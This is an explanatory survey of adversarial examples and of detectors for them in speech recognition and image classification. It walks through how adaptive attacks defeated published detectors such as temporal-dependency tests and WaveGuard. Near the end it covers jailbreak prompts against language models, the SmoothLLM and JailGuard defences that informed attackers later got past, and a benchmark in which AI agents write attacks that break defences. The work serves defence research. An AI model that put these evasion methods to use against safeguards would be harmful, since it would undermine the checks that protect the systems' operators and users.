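Suppose a recording has two frames. The network assigns "a" a probability of 0.6 in the first frame and 0.5 in the second, and assigns the blank 0.4 and 0.5. Three sequences reduce to "a": a-a (0.30), a-blank (0.30) and blank-a (0.20), so the phrase "a" has a probability of 0.80. The negative logarithm of this probability, here 0.22, is the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which is also used to train the network.

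Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, turned this loss into an attack. For a target phrase t, they searched for a perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · CTC(x + δ, t),

subject to a limit on loudness. Each time the attack succeeded, they lowered the limit and continued. They measured loudness in decibels relative to the recording:

dBₓ(δ) = 20 log₁₀( max |δ| ) − 20 log₁₀( max |x| ).

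Carlini and Wagner tried ten target phrases on each of 100 recordings, and DeepSpeech transcribed the chosen phrase exactly every time. The added noise had a mean loudness of −31 dB relative to the speech, so its peak was about 3 per cent of the speech's peak. They compare this to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. The attack also worked on classical music, with noise at a mean of −20 dB. Most audio studies use target phrases because an untargeted attack may produce only a misspelling.

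### Squeezing sound

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, presented at ICLR in 2019, adapted the image squeezers to sound:

- *Quantisation* rounds each number to the nearest multiple of a step such as 256, so 1,000 and 1,100 both become 1,024.
- *Smoothing* replaces each number with the median or mean of a window that includes its three neighbours on each side.
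- *Downsampling* reduces 16,000 numbers per second to 8,000 and then estimates the missing ones.

To compare a transcript with a reference, they used the error rate

ER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I count the substitutions, deletions and insertions that separate the two, and N is the length of the reference. If "turn on the light" becomes "turn off light", one word has changed and one has disappeared, so the word error rate is 2/4, or 50 per cent. The character error rate applies the same formula to letters.

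Yang and colleagues mainly tested whether squeezing restored the original sentence. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, the static attack raised DeepSpeech's word error rate from 3.1 to 102.8 per cent (inserted words can push the rate above 100). Rounding to multiples of 256 lowered it to 29.1 per cent, and raised the rate on ordinary recordings only to 3.5 per cent. Rounding worked less well on Common Voice, a set of volunteers' recordings that DeepSpeech already transcribed poorly. The error rate was still 70.7 per cent on adversarial recordings after rounding, and rose from 27.5 to 42.9 per cent on ordinary ones. A detector only needs squeezing to change the adversarial transcript a lot, even if it doesn't restore the original sentence, but changes to ordinary transcripts cause false alarms.

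They then attacked the squeezers adaptively, using 50 recordings from each dataset.

| Squeezer | Attack success, LibriSpeech | Attack success, Common Voice | Loudness, LibriSpeech | Loudness, Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (static attack) | – | – | −36.1 dB | −35.7 dB |
| Downsampling | 92% | 90% | −21.4 dB | −20.9 dB |
| Rounding to 256 | 98% | 100% | −11.0 dB | −9.5 dB |
| Median smoothing | 98% | 96% | −23.6 dB | −23.4 dB |

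In measurements by Yang and colleagues, defeating rounding raised the noise's peak by 25 dB, making it about 18 times as high. This suggests that listeners could not ignore the extra noise, although Yang and colleagues wrote that they could. Much of the noise was unnecessary, because their attack changed each number only by multiples of 256 when a smaller change can be enough. For example, raising 1,150 to 1,153 makes it round to 1,280 instead of 1,024.

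The alteration can also be random noise. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes a detector by Park and colleagues that adds noise to the recogniser's logits. The noise is chosen to change the transcripts of adversarial recordings but not of ordinary ones. An attacker could probably counter this by raising the logits of the wanted symbols further above the rest, just as attackers countered feature squeezing with a larger confidence margin.

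### Comparing part of a recording with the whole

Yang and colleagues were more optimistic about a test that only shortens the recording. It transcribes the first half alone and compares the result with the opening of the full transcript. For an ordinary recording, the two nearly match. DeepSpeech transcribed one adversarial recording as "this is an adversarial example", but transcribed its first half alone as "thes on adequate". This is probably because DeepSpeech uses the sound on both sides of a frame to choose each letter, and the attack had tuned the perturbation to the complete recording.

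Using word error rate, this *temporal dependency* test had an AUC of 93.0 per cent on LibriSpeech and 93.6 per cent on Common Voice against the static attack. Its designers also tried three adaptive attacks. Perturbing only the first half succeeded 2 per cent of the time. Attacking the two halves separately failed because joining them changed the transcript. The third attack minimised the loss on the whole recording and its first half together. It reduced the AUC to 60.7 per cent by word error rate and 51.8 per cent by character error rate, which is close to guessing.

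They responded by cutting the recording at a random point between 20 and 80 per cent of its length. The table shows how this version performed as the third attack accounted for more cuts.

| Cuts the attack prepared for | AUC of the randomised test |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 88.9% |
| 1/2, 2/3 | 80.1% |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 78.5% |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 74.2% |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 | 73.4% |

Yang and colleagues concluded that the randomised test appeared robust in all cases, but the AUC fell with every cut they added.

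This was the only defence outside image classification among the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues examined. They were confident that the original evaluation contained an error, because the attack often failed even with no limit on distortion, a known sign of a faulty attack. Their own attack minimised almost the same loss as the designers' third one:

L(x′) = CTC(x′, t) + CTC(x′_pre, t_pre).

x′_pre is the shortened recording, and t_pre is the opening of the target phrase, cut to the length of the shortened recording's current transcript. If t_pre were instead the opening of the full recording's current transcript, the two terms would conflict, because that transcript is still wrong for most of the search. They attacked cuts at 25, 50 and 75 per cent at once and found that the result also worked for cuts in between.

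The attack produced the target phrase and fooled the randomised detector every time. The largest change to any audio sample had a median of 46, compared with 41 for a recogniser with no detector, so the noise was only about 1 dB louder. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the designers' attack had failed because of some detail in its code, but could not check because the designers had not released the code.

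### WaveGuard and the cost of an audible attack

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, compared the transcripts of a recording and a transformed copy directly. The detector rejects the recording if the character error rate between the two exceeds a threshold, which was about a third for most transformations. They tested five transformations separately. Three were simple: downsampling, quantisation to 6 bits, and a filter that weakens very low and very high frequencies. The other two rebuild the sound from a compact description of what people hear or how they speak:

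- *Mel inversion* measures the strength of the sound in 80 frequency bands, spaced to match human hearing. It discards the phase (the timing of each wave within its cycle) and then estimates a new waveform from the band strengths.
- *Linear predictive coding*, or LPC, models the vocal tract as a filter. In each window of 25 milliseconds it fits x(n) = Σₖ aₖ x(n − k) + e(n), which predicts each number from the previous 20. It keeps the weights aₖ, replaces the remainder e(n) with random noise and synthesises the speech again.

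Every transformation had an AUC of at least 93 per cent against three static attacks with target phrases, one of which was designed to still work when played aloud in a room. Against a fourth attack, which uses a single noise to garble any recording, the lowest AUC was 91 per cent.

The adaptive attack added the CTC losses for the original and transformed recordings, with the same target phrase for both. For quantisation and filtering, Hussain and colleagues used BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in. When they tried this against LPC, the detector caught every attack, even when the limit on each change was 16,000. They did not take that as proof of robustness, so they wrote differentiable versions of LPC, Mel inversion and downsampling to compute the gradient. They also fixed the random noise in LPC so that the attacker would know it.

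| Transformation | Limit on each change | Mean largest change | Loudness | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | −45.3 dB | – |
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | −44.1 dB | 45% |
| Quantisation | 500 | 215 | −36.7 dB | 11% |
| Downsampling | 500 | 342 | −32.7 dB | 31% |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 94% |
| Mel inversion | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 97% |
| LPC | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 77% |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 92% |
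| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 21% |
| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 48% |

The three simple transformations failed against quiet perturbations. An AUC below 50 per cent means that squeezing usually changed the adversarial transcripts *less* than the ordinary ones, as He and colleagues had found for image squeezers. The quantisation result also confirms that the earlier attack on rounding used more noise than it needed. With 6 bits the levels are 1,024 apart, four times as far as in the test by Yang and colleagues, yet the attack needed far less noise.

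Mel inversion and LPC are the best evidence in this literature that a transformation can make an attack much harder. To defeat them, the attacker needed changes 27 to 30 times as large as against an undefended recogniser, and the noise peaked at 15 to 18 per cent of the speech's peak. That is well above a quiet room's background level, so a listener would probably notice it. By comparison, the dropout test raised distortion on CIFAR-10 about fivefold and left it invisible. The speech transformations discard much of the detail that people cannot hear, so a perturbation has to alter the audible content to survive them. Hussain and colleagues add that the attacker must get every character right in both transcripts, whereas an image attack needs only one label.

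Making a static attack louder did not defeat the detectors either. Both still had an AUC of 99 per cent when perturbations made for the undefended recogniser were scaled up until the largest change was 8,000. Feature squeezing, by contrast, had failed against stronger static attacks.

The measured noise is only an upper limit on what an attacker needs. With changes limited to 500, the adaptive attack on Mel inversion produced the exact target phrase on the untransformed recording only 34 per cent of the time, and the attack on LPC 43 per cent. An attack that ignores the detector manages this every time with a mean change of 81. The search was therefore optimising its combined loss poorly, with both terms given a fixed, equal weight. Alternating between the two goals, as Bryniarski and colleagues did for images, might succeed with less noise. Counting a detector as defeated only when its AUC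 falls to 50 per cent is also generous to the detector. LPC was already poor at an AUC of 77 per cent, which took less than half as much noise.

### Speech defences since WaveGuard

Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, changed the recogniser itself to rely on what people can hear. Their adaptive attacks also remained clearly perceptible, as a listening test confirmed. Simple squeezers have done less well in speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking. In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022), smoothing, downsampling and two frequency filters were almost useless against strong static attacks.

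In *Attacks as Defenses*, Abdullah, Karleka and colleagues (2023) reported the first attack to break all five WaveGuard transformations. They wanted to stop speech recognisers from transcribing audio CAPTCHAs, the spoken tests websites use to keep out bots. Their method clips the strongest frequencies and adds noise until the recogniser returns an empty transcript. Of 1,000 recordings, 17 per cent produced some text after quantisation, and at most 1 per cent did after each of the other transformations. A recording whose transcript is empty both before and after a transformation would also pass a test that compares the two transcripts.

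But silencing a recogniser is easier than making it output a chosen command. The recordings also only had to be intelligible, so a listener could well notice the distortion. The attack therefore does not contradict Hussain and colleagues' finding that forcing a target phrase takes heavy distortion.

Attacks that don't add noise to the waveform are a more serious challenge. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered a neural network's internal description of the speech and used a second network to turn it back into sound. Listeners judged 86 per cent of the altered recordings indistinguishable from the originals. With WaveGuard applied before transcription, the word error rate of the recogniser Whisper-small still rose from 6.8 to 57.0 per cent, though an older attack reached 55.4. Liao and colleagues didn't test whether the detector would catch these recordings,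 because they used WaveGuard to clean the audio and didn't compare transcripts. The new attack had no target phrase, but two wrong transcripts can still differ enough to trigger an alarm.

### Random edits to prompts

Language models that accept speech are open to similar attacks. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), noise reduction stopped every targeted attack that reached the model through a microphone, but 70 per cent still worked when the attacker supplied the original audio file. These attacks were not designed to get past the filter, and the paper warns that an informed attacker could adapt to it. For text, the usual threat is a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make the model give an answer it was trained to refuse. SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and returns a refusal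 if the model refuses most of them. This works against jailbreaks that depend on an exact string of odd characters, because changing a few characters can break them. JailGuard, from the same year, is closer to the detectors for images and speech. It alters the input in several ways and raises an alarm if the model's answers differ too much in meaning.

Text is discrete, so an attacker has to search among whole substitutions. This makes gradients harder to use, but the attacker has far more freedom because a jailbreak doesn't have to resemble an original, as an adversarial photograph does. The attacker can write a new prompt of any length, in ordinary sentences whose meaning survives a few typing errors. Mel inversion and LPC helped mainly by pushing attackers over a distortion limit, and random edits to a prompt can't do this because there is no such limit. By 2025 and 2026, informed attackers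 had got past most of the prompt defences that researchers tested against them.

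## Why the statistics could be imitated, and what a noise test can guarantee

The table sets the main cases side by side. Their false positive rates differ, so it allows only a rough comparison between rows.

| What the detector measures | Static attacks | Attackers who knew the detector | Step that broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in probabilities when the image is made coarser (CIFAR-10) | 84.5% detected | Every attack on an earlier version succeeded | Following gradients through the median filter and checking the rounded copy |
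| Spread of predictions across thinned networks (CIFAR-10) | 95% detected | 98% of attacks succeeded | Fooling many thinned networks at once |
| Rise in rival classes' log-odds under noise (CIFAR-10) | 99.1% detected | 0% detected | Copying the logits of an ordinary image |
| Shift under noise, and steps to the boundary (ImageNet) | 99.0% detected | 0% detected | Searching the line between the original and an overconfident adversarial image |
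| Disagreement with a classifier trained on wavelets (CIFAR-10) | AUC of at least 95% | Every attack succeeded at a budget of 0.031 | Working on one objective at each gradient step |
| Agreement with 50 altered copies (CIFAR-10) | 82.8% of PGD detected | 92% of attacks succeeded at 8/255 | The same |
| Difference between transcripts of part and whole (speech) | AUC of about 93% | Every attack succeeded | Giving the shortened recording a consistent target phrase |
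| Change in transcript after Mel inversion (speech) | AUC of at least 93% | AUC of 48%, with noise peaking at 18% of the speech's peak | Differentiating the transformation and allowing much louder noise |

### Habits of the attack, or freedom in the image

These failures have two possible explanations. The statistics may have measured features of standard attacks that aren't needed to fool the network, such as stopping just past the decision boundary. Or an attacker may have so many pixel values to adjust that an image can meet a few extra conditions and still fool the network. Designers could fix the first problem by training on better attacks, but not the second.

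The detectors clearly failed in part because they relied on the habits of particular attacks, since attacks that ignored the detector got past feature squeezing and the dropout test by going further beyond the decision boundary. But the log-odds test was still defeated after it was trained on better attacks. Attackers could evidently make the ten logits match those of a clean input, whatever rule the detector applied to them.

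Attackers could probably imitate the statistics because an image has many more values than a detector measures. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and matching ten logits imposes only ten conditions on them. A small change δ to the image moves each logit by about g·δ, where g is that logit's gradient with respect to the image. To first order, the image can therefore move in at least 3,062 independent directions without changing any of the ten logits.

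The attacker still pays in distortion, and the price depends on the angle between the gradients. Suppose that moving straight along the classifier's gradient would change the label at a distance r, but the attacker must also hold one detection statistic constant. If c is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, the shortest change that does both has length

r / √(1 − c²).

If the gradients are perpendicular, c is 0 and the attacker still needs only r. At c = −0.6 the attacker needs 1.25r, and at c = −0.99 about 7r. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so extra conditions would barely increase the perturbation needed if the detector's gradient were unrelated to the classifier's.

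That last assumption makes the argument a heuristic. A detector and a classifier respond to the same image, and Bryniarski and colleagues found that their gradients often point in nearly opposite directions. The formula also holds only for changes so small that the gradients stay constant. Moreover, the number of conditions does not determine whether an attacker can meet them. If a person labelled every image and rejected those the network labelled differently, the attacker would face only one condition but could not meet it with a faint perturbation. One-bit rounding of MNIST digits may be nearly as hard to evade when the attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3.

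### Three detectors at once

Combining detectors adds conditions that an adversarial example must meet, so attacking a combination tests how much harder those conditions make the attack. Warren He and colleagues, who defeated feature squeezing in 2017, also attacked a combination of three detectors on CIFAR-10. The first, by Gong and colleagues, was a network trained to recognise adversarial images directly. The second, by Metzen and colleagues, was a network trained on the classifier's inner layers. The third was the density estimate that Feinman and colleagues had paired with dropout. The combination rejected an image if any of the three did.

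The attack folded the detectors into the classifier as an eleventh class. If D(x) is the highest of the three detectors' scores, which is positive when at least one rejects, the new class has the logit

( D(x) + 1 ) · maxᵢ Z(x)ᵢ.

If the highest ordinary logit is 8 and D is 0.5, the new class scores 12, so the classifier predicts it. If D is −0.5, the new class scores only 4, and the classifier predicts one of the original classes. An ordinary C&W attack on this enlarged classifier, aimed at any of the original ten classes, therefore finds an image that all three detectors accept.

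The adaptive attack always succeeded. The mean L2 distortion rose from 0.11 without any detector to 0.18 with all three, an increase of about 60 per cent. Spread evenly over the image, a distortion of 0.18 would change each colour value by less than one brightness step. He et al. also report that the strongest detector alone required nearly as much distortion as all three combined.

They suspected that the detectors shared weaknesses, so they built examples against each detector separately and tested them on the other two.

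| Examples built against | Pass Gong's network | Pass Metzen's network | Pass the density test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's network | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's network | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| The density test | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The density test added almost nothing, since at least 92 per cent of the examples built against either network also passed it. But each network caught about half of the examples built against the other, so shared weaknesses explain only part of the result. An attack that accounted for both networks and the density test still found images that passed all three, with little extra difficulty, as we would expect from the counting argument.

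He et al. found a similar pattern in a larger ensemble for MNIST, proposed by Abbasi and Gagné. It has one network for all ten digits and 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits, and treats disagreement among them as suspicious. The subsets come in complementary pairs, so each digit belongs to exactly ten of them, and an attacker has to fool those ten specialists and the general network. The attack achieved unanimous agreement on every image, with a mean distortion of 2.50, 81 per cent more than for a single network. If the eleven gradients had been perpendicular and each network equally hard to fool, the distortion would have had to rise by a factor of √11, or about 3.3, instead of 1.81, so the networks' weaknesses must have overlapped heavily.

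Combining detectors also makes the defender reject more ordinary images. Three independent detectors that each reject 5 per cent of these images together reject about 14 per cent.

### What Gaussian noise can guarantee

A statistic can rule out small attacks if small changes to the image can change it only slightly. In a noise test, the share of noisy copies that receive a given label has this property.

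Let η be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every value, and suppose that the network gives class A to a share p of the noisy copies of an image x. An attacker now moves the image by δ, and the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The region that the network labels A may have any shape. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the cloud loses the most if that region has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and the cloud moves straight towards it. A flat boundary that leaves a share p on A's side lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. After the move it is nearer by ‖δ‖, the L2 length of δ. Hence

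share of A at x + δ ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This stays above one half, so A still wins, as long as

‖δ‖ < σ Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ at 0.25 and p at 0.9, the radius is 0.32. If the attacker moves the image by 0.2, at least 68 per cent of the noisy copies still get label A.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved this bound in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, and showed that no larger radius holds for every classifier. Randomised smoothing uses the majority label as the classifier's answer. A detector can instead use the majority as a check, rejecting an image when the classifier labels it differently from most of its noisy copies. If A is the true class, any image within the radius that gets a wrong label disagrees with the majority, so the detector rejects it. This holds even if the attacker knows everything about the detector except the noise it will draw.

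A stricter rule doubles the distance. Suppose the detector accepts a label only if at least 90 per cent of the noisy copies share it. At the original image, where A has 90 per cent, a wrong class has at most 10. By the same reasoning, moving the image by δ can raise the wrong class's share to no more than

Φ( ‖δ‖/σ − Φ⁻¹(0.9) ),

which reaches 90 per cent only when ‖δ‖ is 0.64. At a distance of 0.5 the wrong class might win as many as 76 per cent of the copies, but the detector would still reject the image. The price is that it also rejects every ordinary image whose label is less stable than that.

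These distances are small. A radius of 0.32 roughly matches the mean L2 distortion of 0.33 that Carlini and Wagner needed to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 network, but most tests allow attackers far more. The usual budget of 8/255 for every colour value allows an L2 change of up to

(8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74.

The majority rule could cover that with σ at 0.25 only if fewer than two in a trillion noisy copies of an ordinary image lost the image's label. The defender could not verify this. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9 per cent confident only that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95.

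More noise extends the radius for a given p, but it also obscures the image, which lowers p. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee the right label within an L2 distance of 0.5 for 49 per cent of images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised this to 71 per cent by cleaning the noisy copies with a diffusion model. On ImageNet images, a budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of about 12.

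The noise tests in the table used far too little noise for a useful guarantee. Hu and colleagues set σ to 0.1 on ImageNet. With that noise and p at 0.9, a majority rule would protect an image against L2 changes of up to 0.13, but their attacker could change each colour value by up to 0.1, which allowed an L2 change of nearly 39.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

The factor of two between the majority rule and the stricter rule is an instance of a general relation between detection and classification. Tramèr proved it for any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. A detector counts as robust on an image x, up to a distance ε, if it accepts x with the right label and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. From such a detector one can build a classifier that is robust up to ε/2:

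1. Run the detector on the input x′. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search everything within ε/2 of x′ for an input that the detector accepts, and return that input's label.

If an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to get x′, the search will find an accepted input, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x. The detector gives every accepted input in that range the right label, so the classifier labels x′ correctly.

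The same rule holds for error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 yields a slow detector robust up to ε. Both constructions are slow because they require an exhaustive search, since gradient descent might miss the one point that determines the result.

The classifier implied by the detector is slow, but it needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that a lack of data currently limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. Adversarial training already reaches 100 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10's training images but does much worse on new ones. Nobody knows how to turn extra computation into a large gain in robustness, so a detector that implies such a gain deserves suspicion.

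To apply this to published results, Tramèr estimated the accuracy under attack that each detector's own figures implied:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + ordinary test error).

He compared this with the best classifier available at half the distance. The table gives four of the fourteen detectors.

| Detector | Dataset | Distance ε | Implied accuracy at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
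|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Dropout and density | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues (2019) | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Log-odds test | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

Twelve of the fourteen detectors implied a classifier better than any that existed, but none of their papers claimed such a breakthrough. One paper reported that its MNIST detector missed at most 5 per cent of adaptive attacks with L2 changes of up to 8.9, at a false positive rate of 20 per cent. A change of 8.9 is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed changes that large could often replace a 1 with a genuine 7, which a detector should not reject.

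The log-odds test is one of the two that passed this check, but attackers still reduced its detection rate to zero. Its results against static attacks would have implied an accuracy of about 95 per cent, well above the 79 per cent for classifiers, so the 66 per cent evidently comes from its designers' own adaptive attack. A claim can pass the check and still be wrong, because the check only catches claims that are implausibly high.

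Results for defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, one classifier has a proven accuracy of 39 per cent at 4/255, and a certified detector has 37 per cent at 8/255. At twice those distances, the classifier has 33 per cent and the detector 32 per cent. Unlike the slow construction, the detector runs fast enough to use.

### Two detectors from late 2026

Designers now often attack their own detectors. Two recent detectors, neither of which adds noise or transforms the image, show how much this has improved the evidence.

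In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) transferred a detector from one network to another so that a defender who replaces the classifier need not build a new detector from scratch. The detector condenses the activations at each of four depths of the network into a short list of numbers and measures how similar the four lists are. They tested it on three datasets and three pairs of networks against four attacks, all with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Each attack maximised the classifier's loss minus the detector's loss for the label "clean", with equal weights.

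The transferred detector had a mean AUC of 87.7 per cent, compared with 84.0 for one trained from scratch on the new network. With a fixed threshold, the transferred detector correctly classified 70.8 per cent of images as clean or adversarial.

The attacks may have been weak. The AUC was 83.6 per cent against a single gradient step and 91.2 per cent against a 100-step attack, though the longer attack should have been harder to detect. Some single-step images may have failed to fool the classifier, which would make this comparison less reliable. The equal weights also let an attack keep raising the classifier's loss long after the label had changed. Classifier accuracy under attack already averaged only 9 per cent, so the attacks could gain little more by fooling the classifier. Running orthogonal PGD would have shown whether they could lower the detection rate by accepting less success against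 the classifier.

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, gives further reason to doubt the AUC. It directly attacked four existing kinds of detector, including one that learns to recognise adversarial images from inner activations. That detector's AUC on CIFAR-10 fell to 3 per cent. All four detectors accepted at least 97 per cent of the adversarial images on each dataset.

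Their own detector in that paper uses a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. At every training step, an attack looks for an image that the classifier mislabels and on which the verifier loses the true class, and the verifier then learns to label that image correctly. In use, the detection statistic is

A(x) = 1 − (verifier's probability for the classifier's label).

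If the classifier labels an image "frog" and the verifier gives frog a probability of 0.03, the score is 0.97. Each class has its own threshold, chosen so that the detector rejects about 5 per cent of ordinary images.

The table gives the share of successful attacks that the detector accepted. Of these attacks, the training included only PGD. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

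| Attack on classifier and verifier | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ 8/255 | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| APGD, L∞ 8/255 | 57.5% | 56.8% | 51.2% |
| C&W-style, L2 3.0 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

The size of the budget may explain much of the last row, which the paper treats as a weakness against a different norm. On 32 × 32 images, the C&W-style attack's L2 limit of 3.0 is well above the 1.74 that PGD's L∞ budget allows. STL-10 photographs are 96 × 96, and if the networks received them at full size, PGD could make an L2 change of up to 5.2, more than the C&W-style attack could.

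The detector depended almost entirely on training against attacks on the verifier. Without that training, the AUC under PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.7 to 1.0 per cent in one run. Another part of the method gave the training images internal activations similar to those of the target class. This improved accuracy on ordinary images but made the detector miss more attacks. It accepted 57.2 per cent of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with this part and 51.1 per cent without it.

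These numbers are believable, partly because they are modest. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the verifier caught 21.5 per cent of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. Counting ordinary errors and false alarms, the classifier and verifier together are safe on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of images at a perturbation of 8/255. Tramèr's comparison included an adversarially trained classifier that kept 59 per cent accuracy at 10/255 without a detector. The comparison is uneven, because that classifier was the best of its time and the verifier is a small network. However, the verifier lets the operator keep a classifier that is right on 93 per cent of ordinary images.

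### Attackers who do not adapt

Many attackers will never study the defence. They may run a published attack with its default settings or reuse someone else's images, and in those cases the relevant results are in the static column of the opening table. A detector that catches 80 or 90 per cent of such attempts is useful, particularly because the operator can add it without retraining the classifier. Its alarms also alert the operator to attempted attacks.

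Even here, the static detection rates overstate how well the detectors work, because a stronger attack can evade some of them without taking them into account. The evidence on black-box attackers is limited. The log-odds detector in the main test rejected too many ordinary images for the result to show much, and dropout did not hinder attacks made through a substitute network.

Testing images in batches makes a stronger case. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, compare a batch of recent inputs with a reference set of ordinary images, using features from the classifier's last hidden layer. One of their two statistics measures how widely the features of a batch spread:

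V = 1 − (average similarity between pairs of images in the batch).

If pairs of ordinary images have an average similarity of 0.6 and pairs in the new batch have 0.8, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.2 (one minus each average), and the statistic is their squared difference, 0.04. The other statistic comes from a noise test, which adds Gaussian noise to each image several times, records how the features vary together, and compares these patterns between the ordinary images and the new batch.

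The detector sets its threshold by pooling both sets, dividing the pool at random many times and recomputing the combined statistic each time. It raises an alarm if the statistic for the original division exceeds 95 per cent of those for the random divisions. This guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 5 per cent per batch, provided that ordinary traffic resembles the reference set.

The table shows how often the detector flagged batches made up entirely of adversarial CIFAR-10 images, with an L∞ budget of 4/255. The adaptive attack added the statistic under test to PGD's loss.

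| Statistic | 10 images, static | 10 images, adaptive | 50 images, static | 50 images, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 100% | 18.6% | 100% | 61.4% |
| Response to noise | 48.6% | 38.8% | 100% | 91.4% |
| Both combined | 100% | 81.8% | 100% | 100% |

Against PGD that ignores the detector, ten images are enough for certain detection. The spread statistic lost most of its power when an attacker targeted it, as the single-image statistics had. The combination performed much better, but the attack on it had to balance several aims in one loss, and this kind of balancing has concealed weaknesses in other detectors. Zhou and colleagues also proved that detection becomes certain as batches grow, provided that ordinary and adversarial images differ in at least one of the two measured quantities, but an adaptive attacker tries to remove that difference.

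An attacker who needs only one success can evade a batch test more easily by mixing adversarial images with ordinary ones. With ten PGD images among 40 ordinary ones, the combined test raised an alarm 35 per cent of the time, and the spread statistic alone did so 78 per cent of the time. A single adversarial image in a large stream would be even harder to detect. An alarm also does not show which images are adversarial, and a harmless change in the traffic can trigger it.

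### AI agents that write the attack

The protection against attackers who do not adapt depends on how much work adapting takes, and language models can now do some of that work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to measure how much of it the models can do. From 612,495 papers, they found 211 distinct defences with public code. They got the code running for 46 papers, which gave them 51 implementations, and added 24 published defences that Google had rewritten in clean code as exercises for students.

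An AI agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and the usual L∞ budget, and must write a program that alters the images. It breaks the defence if accuracy on the altered images falls below half its normal level. The collection of defences includes detectors, but the published scores do not separate them from the others. The latest scores come from the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues presented at ICML in July 2025.

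| Attacker | Student exercises broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The gap between the columns comes largely from software problems. The March version recorded where each agent got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on research code at the time, got 31 of the 51 implementations to run in the required form. It made 22 of them differentiable, attacked 13 usefully with a single step and broke 11 with PGD. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version lacks.

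Some failures concerned the attack itself. When a defence supplied gradients that pointed in useless directions, the agent never found a remedy such as BPDA, and putting a published attack on the same defence into the model's context did not help much.

The agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. Models have become far better at programming since those tests, so the scores probably understate what an attacker could now automate. Studying a published detector may already cost an attacker only a few dollars, so it is risky to rely on one on the assumption that attackers won't bother.
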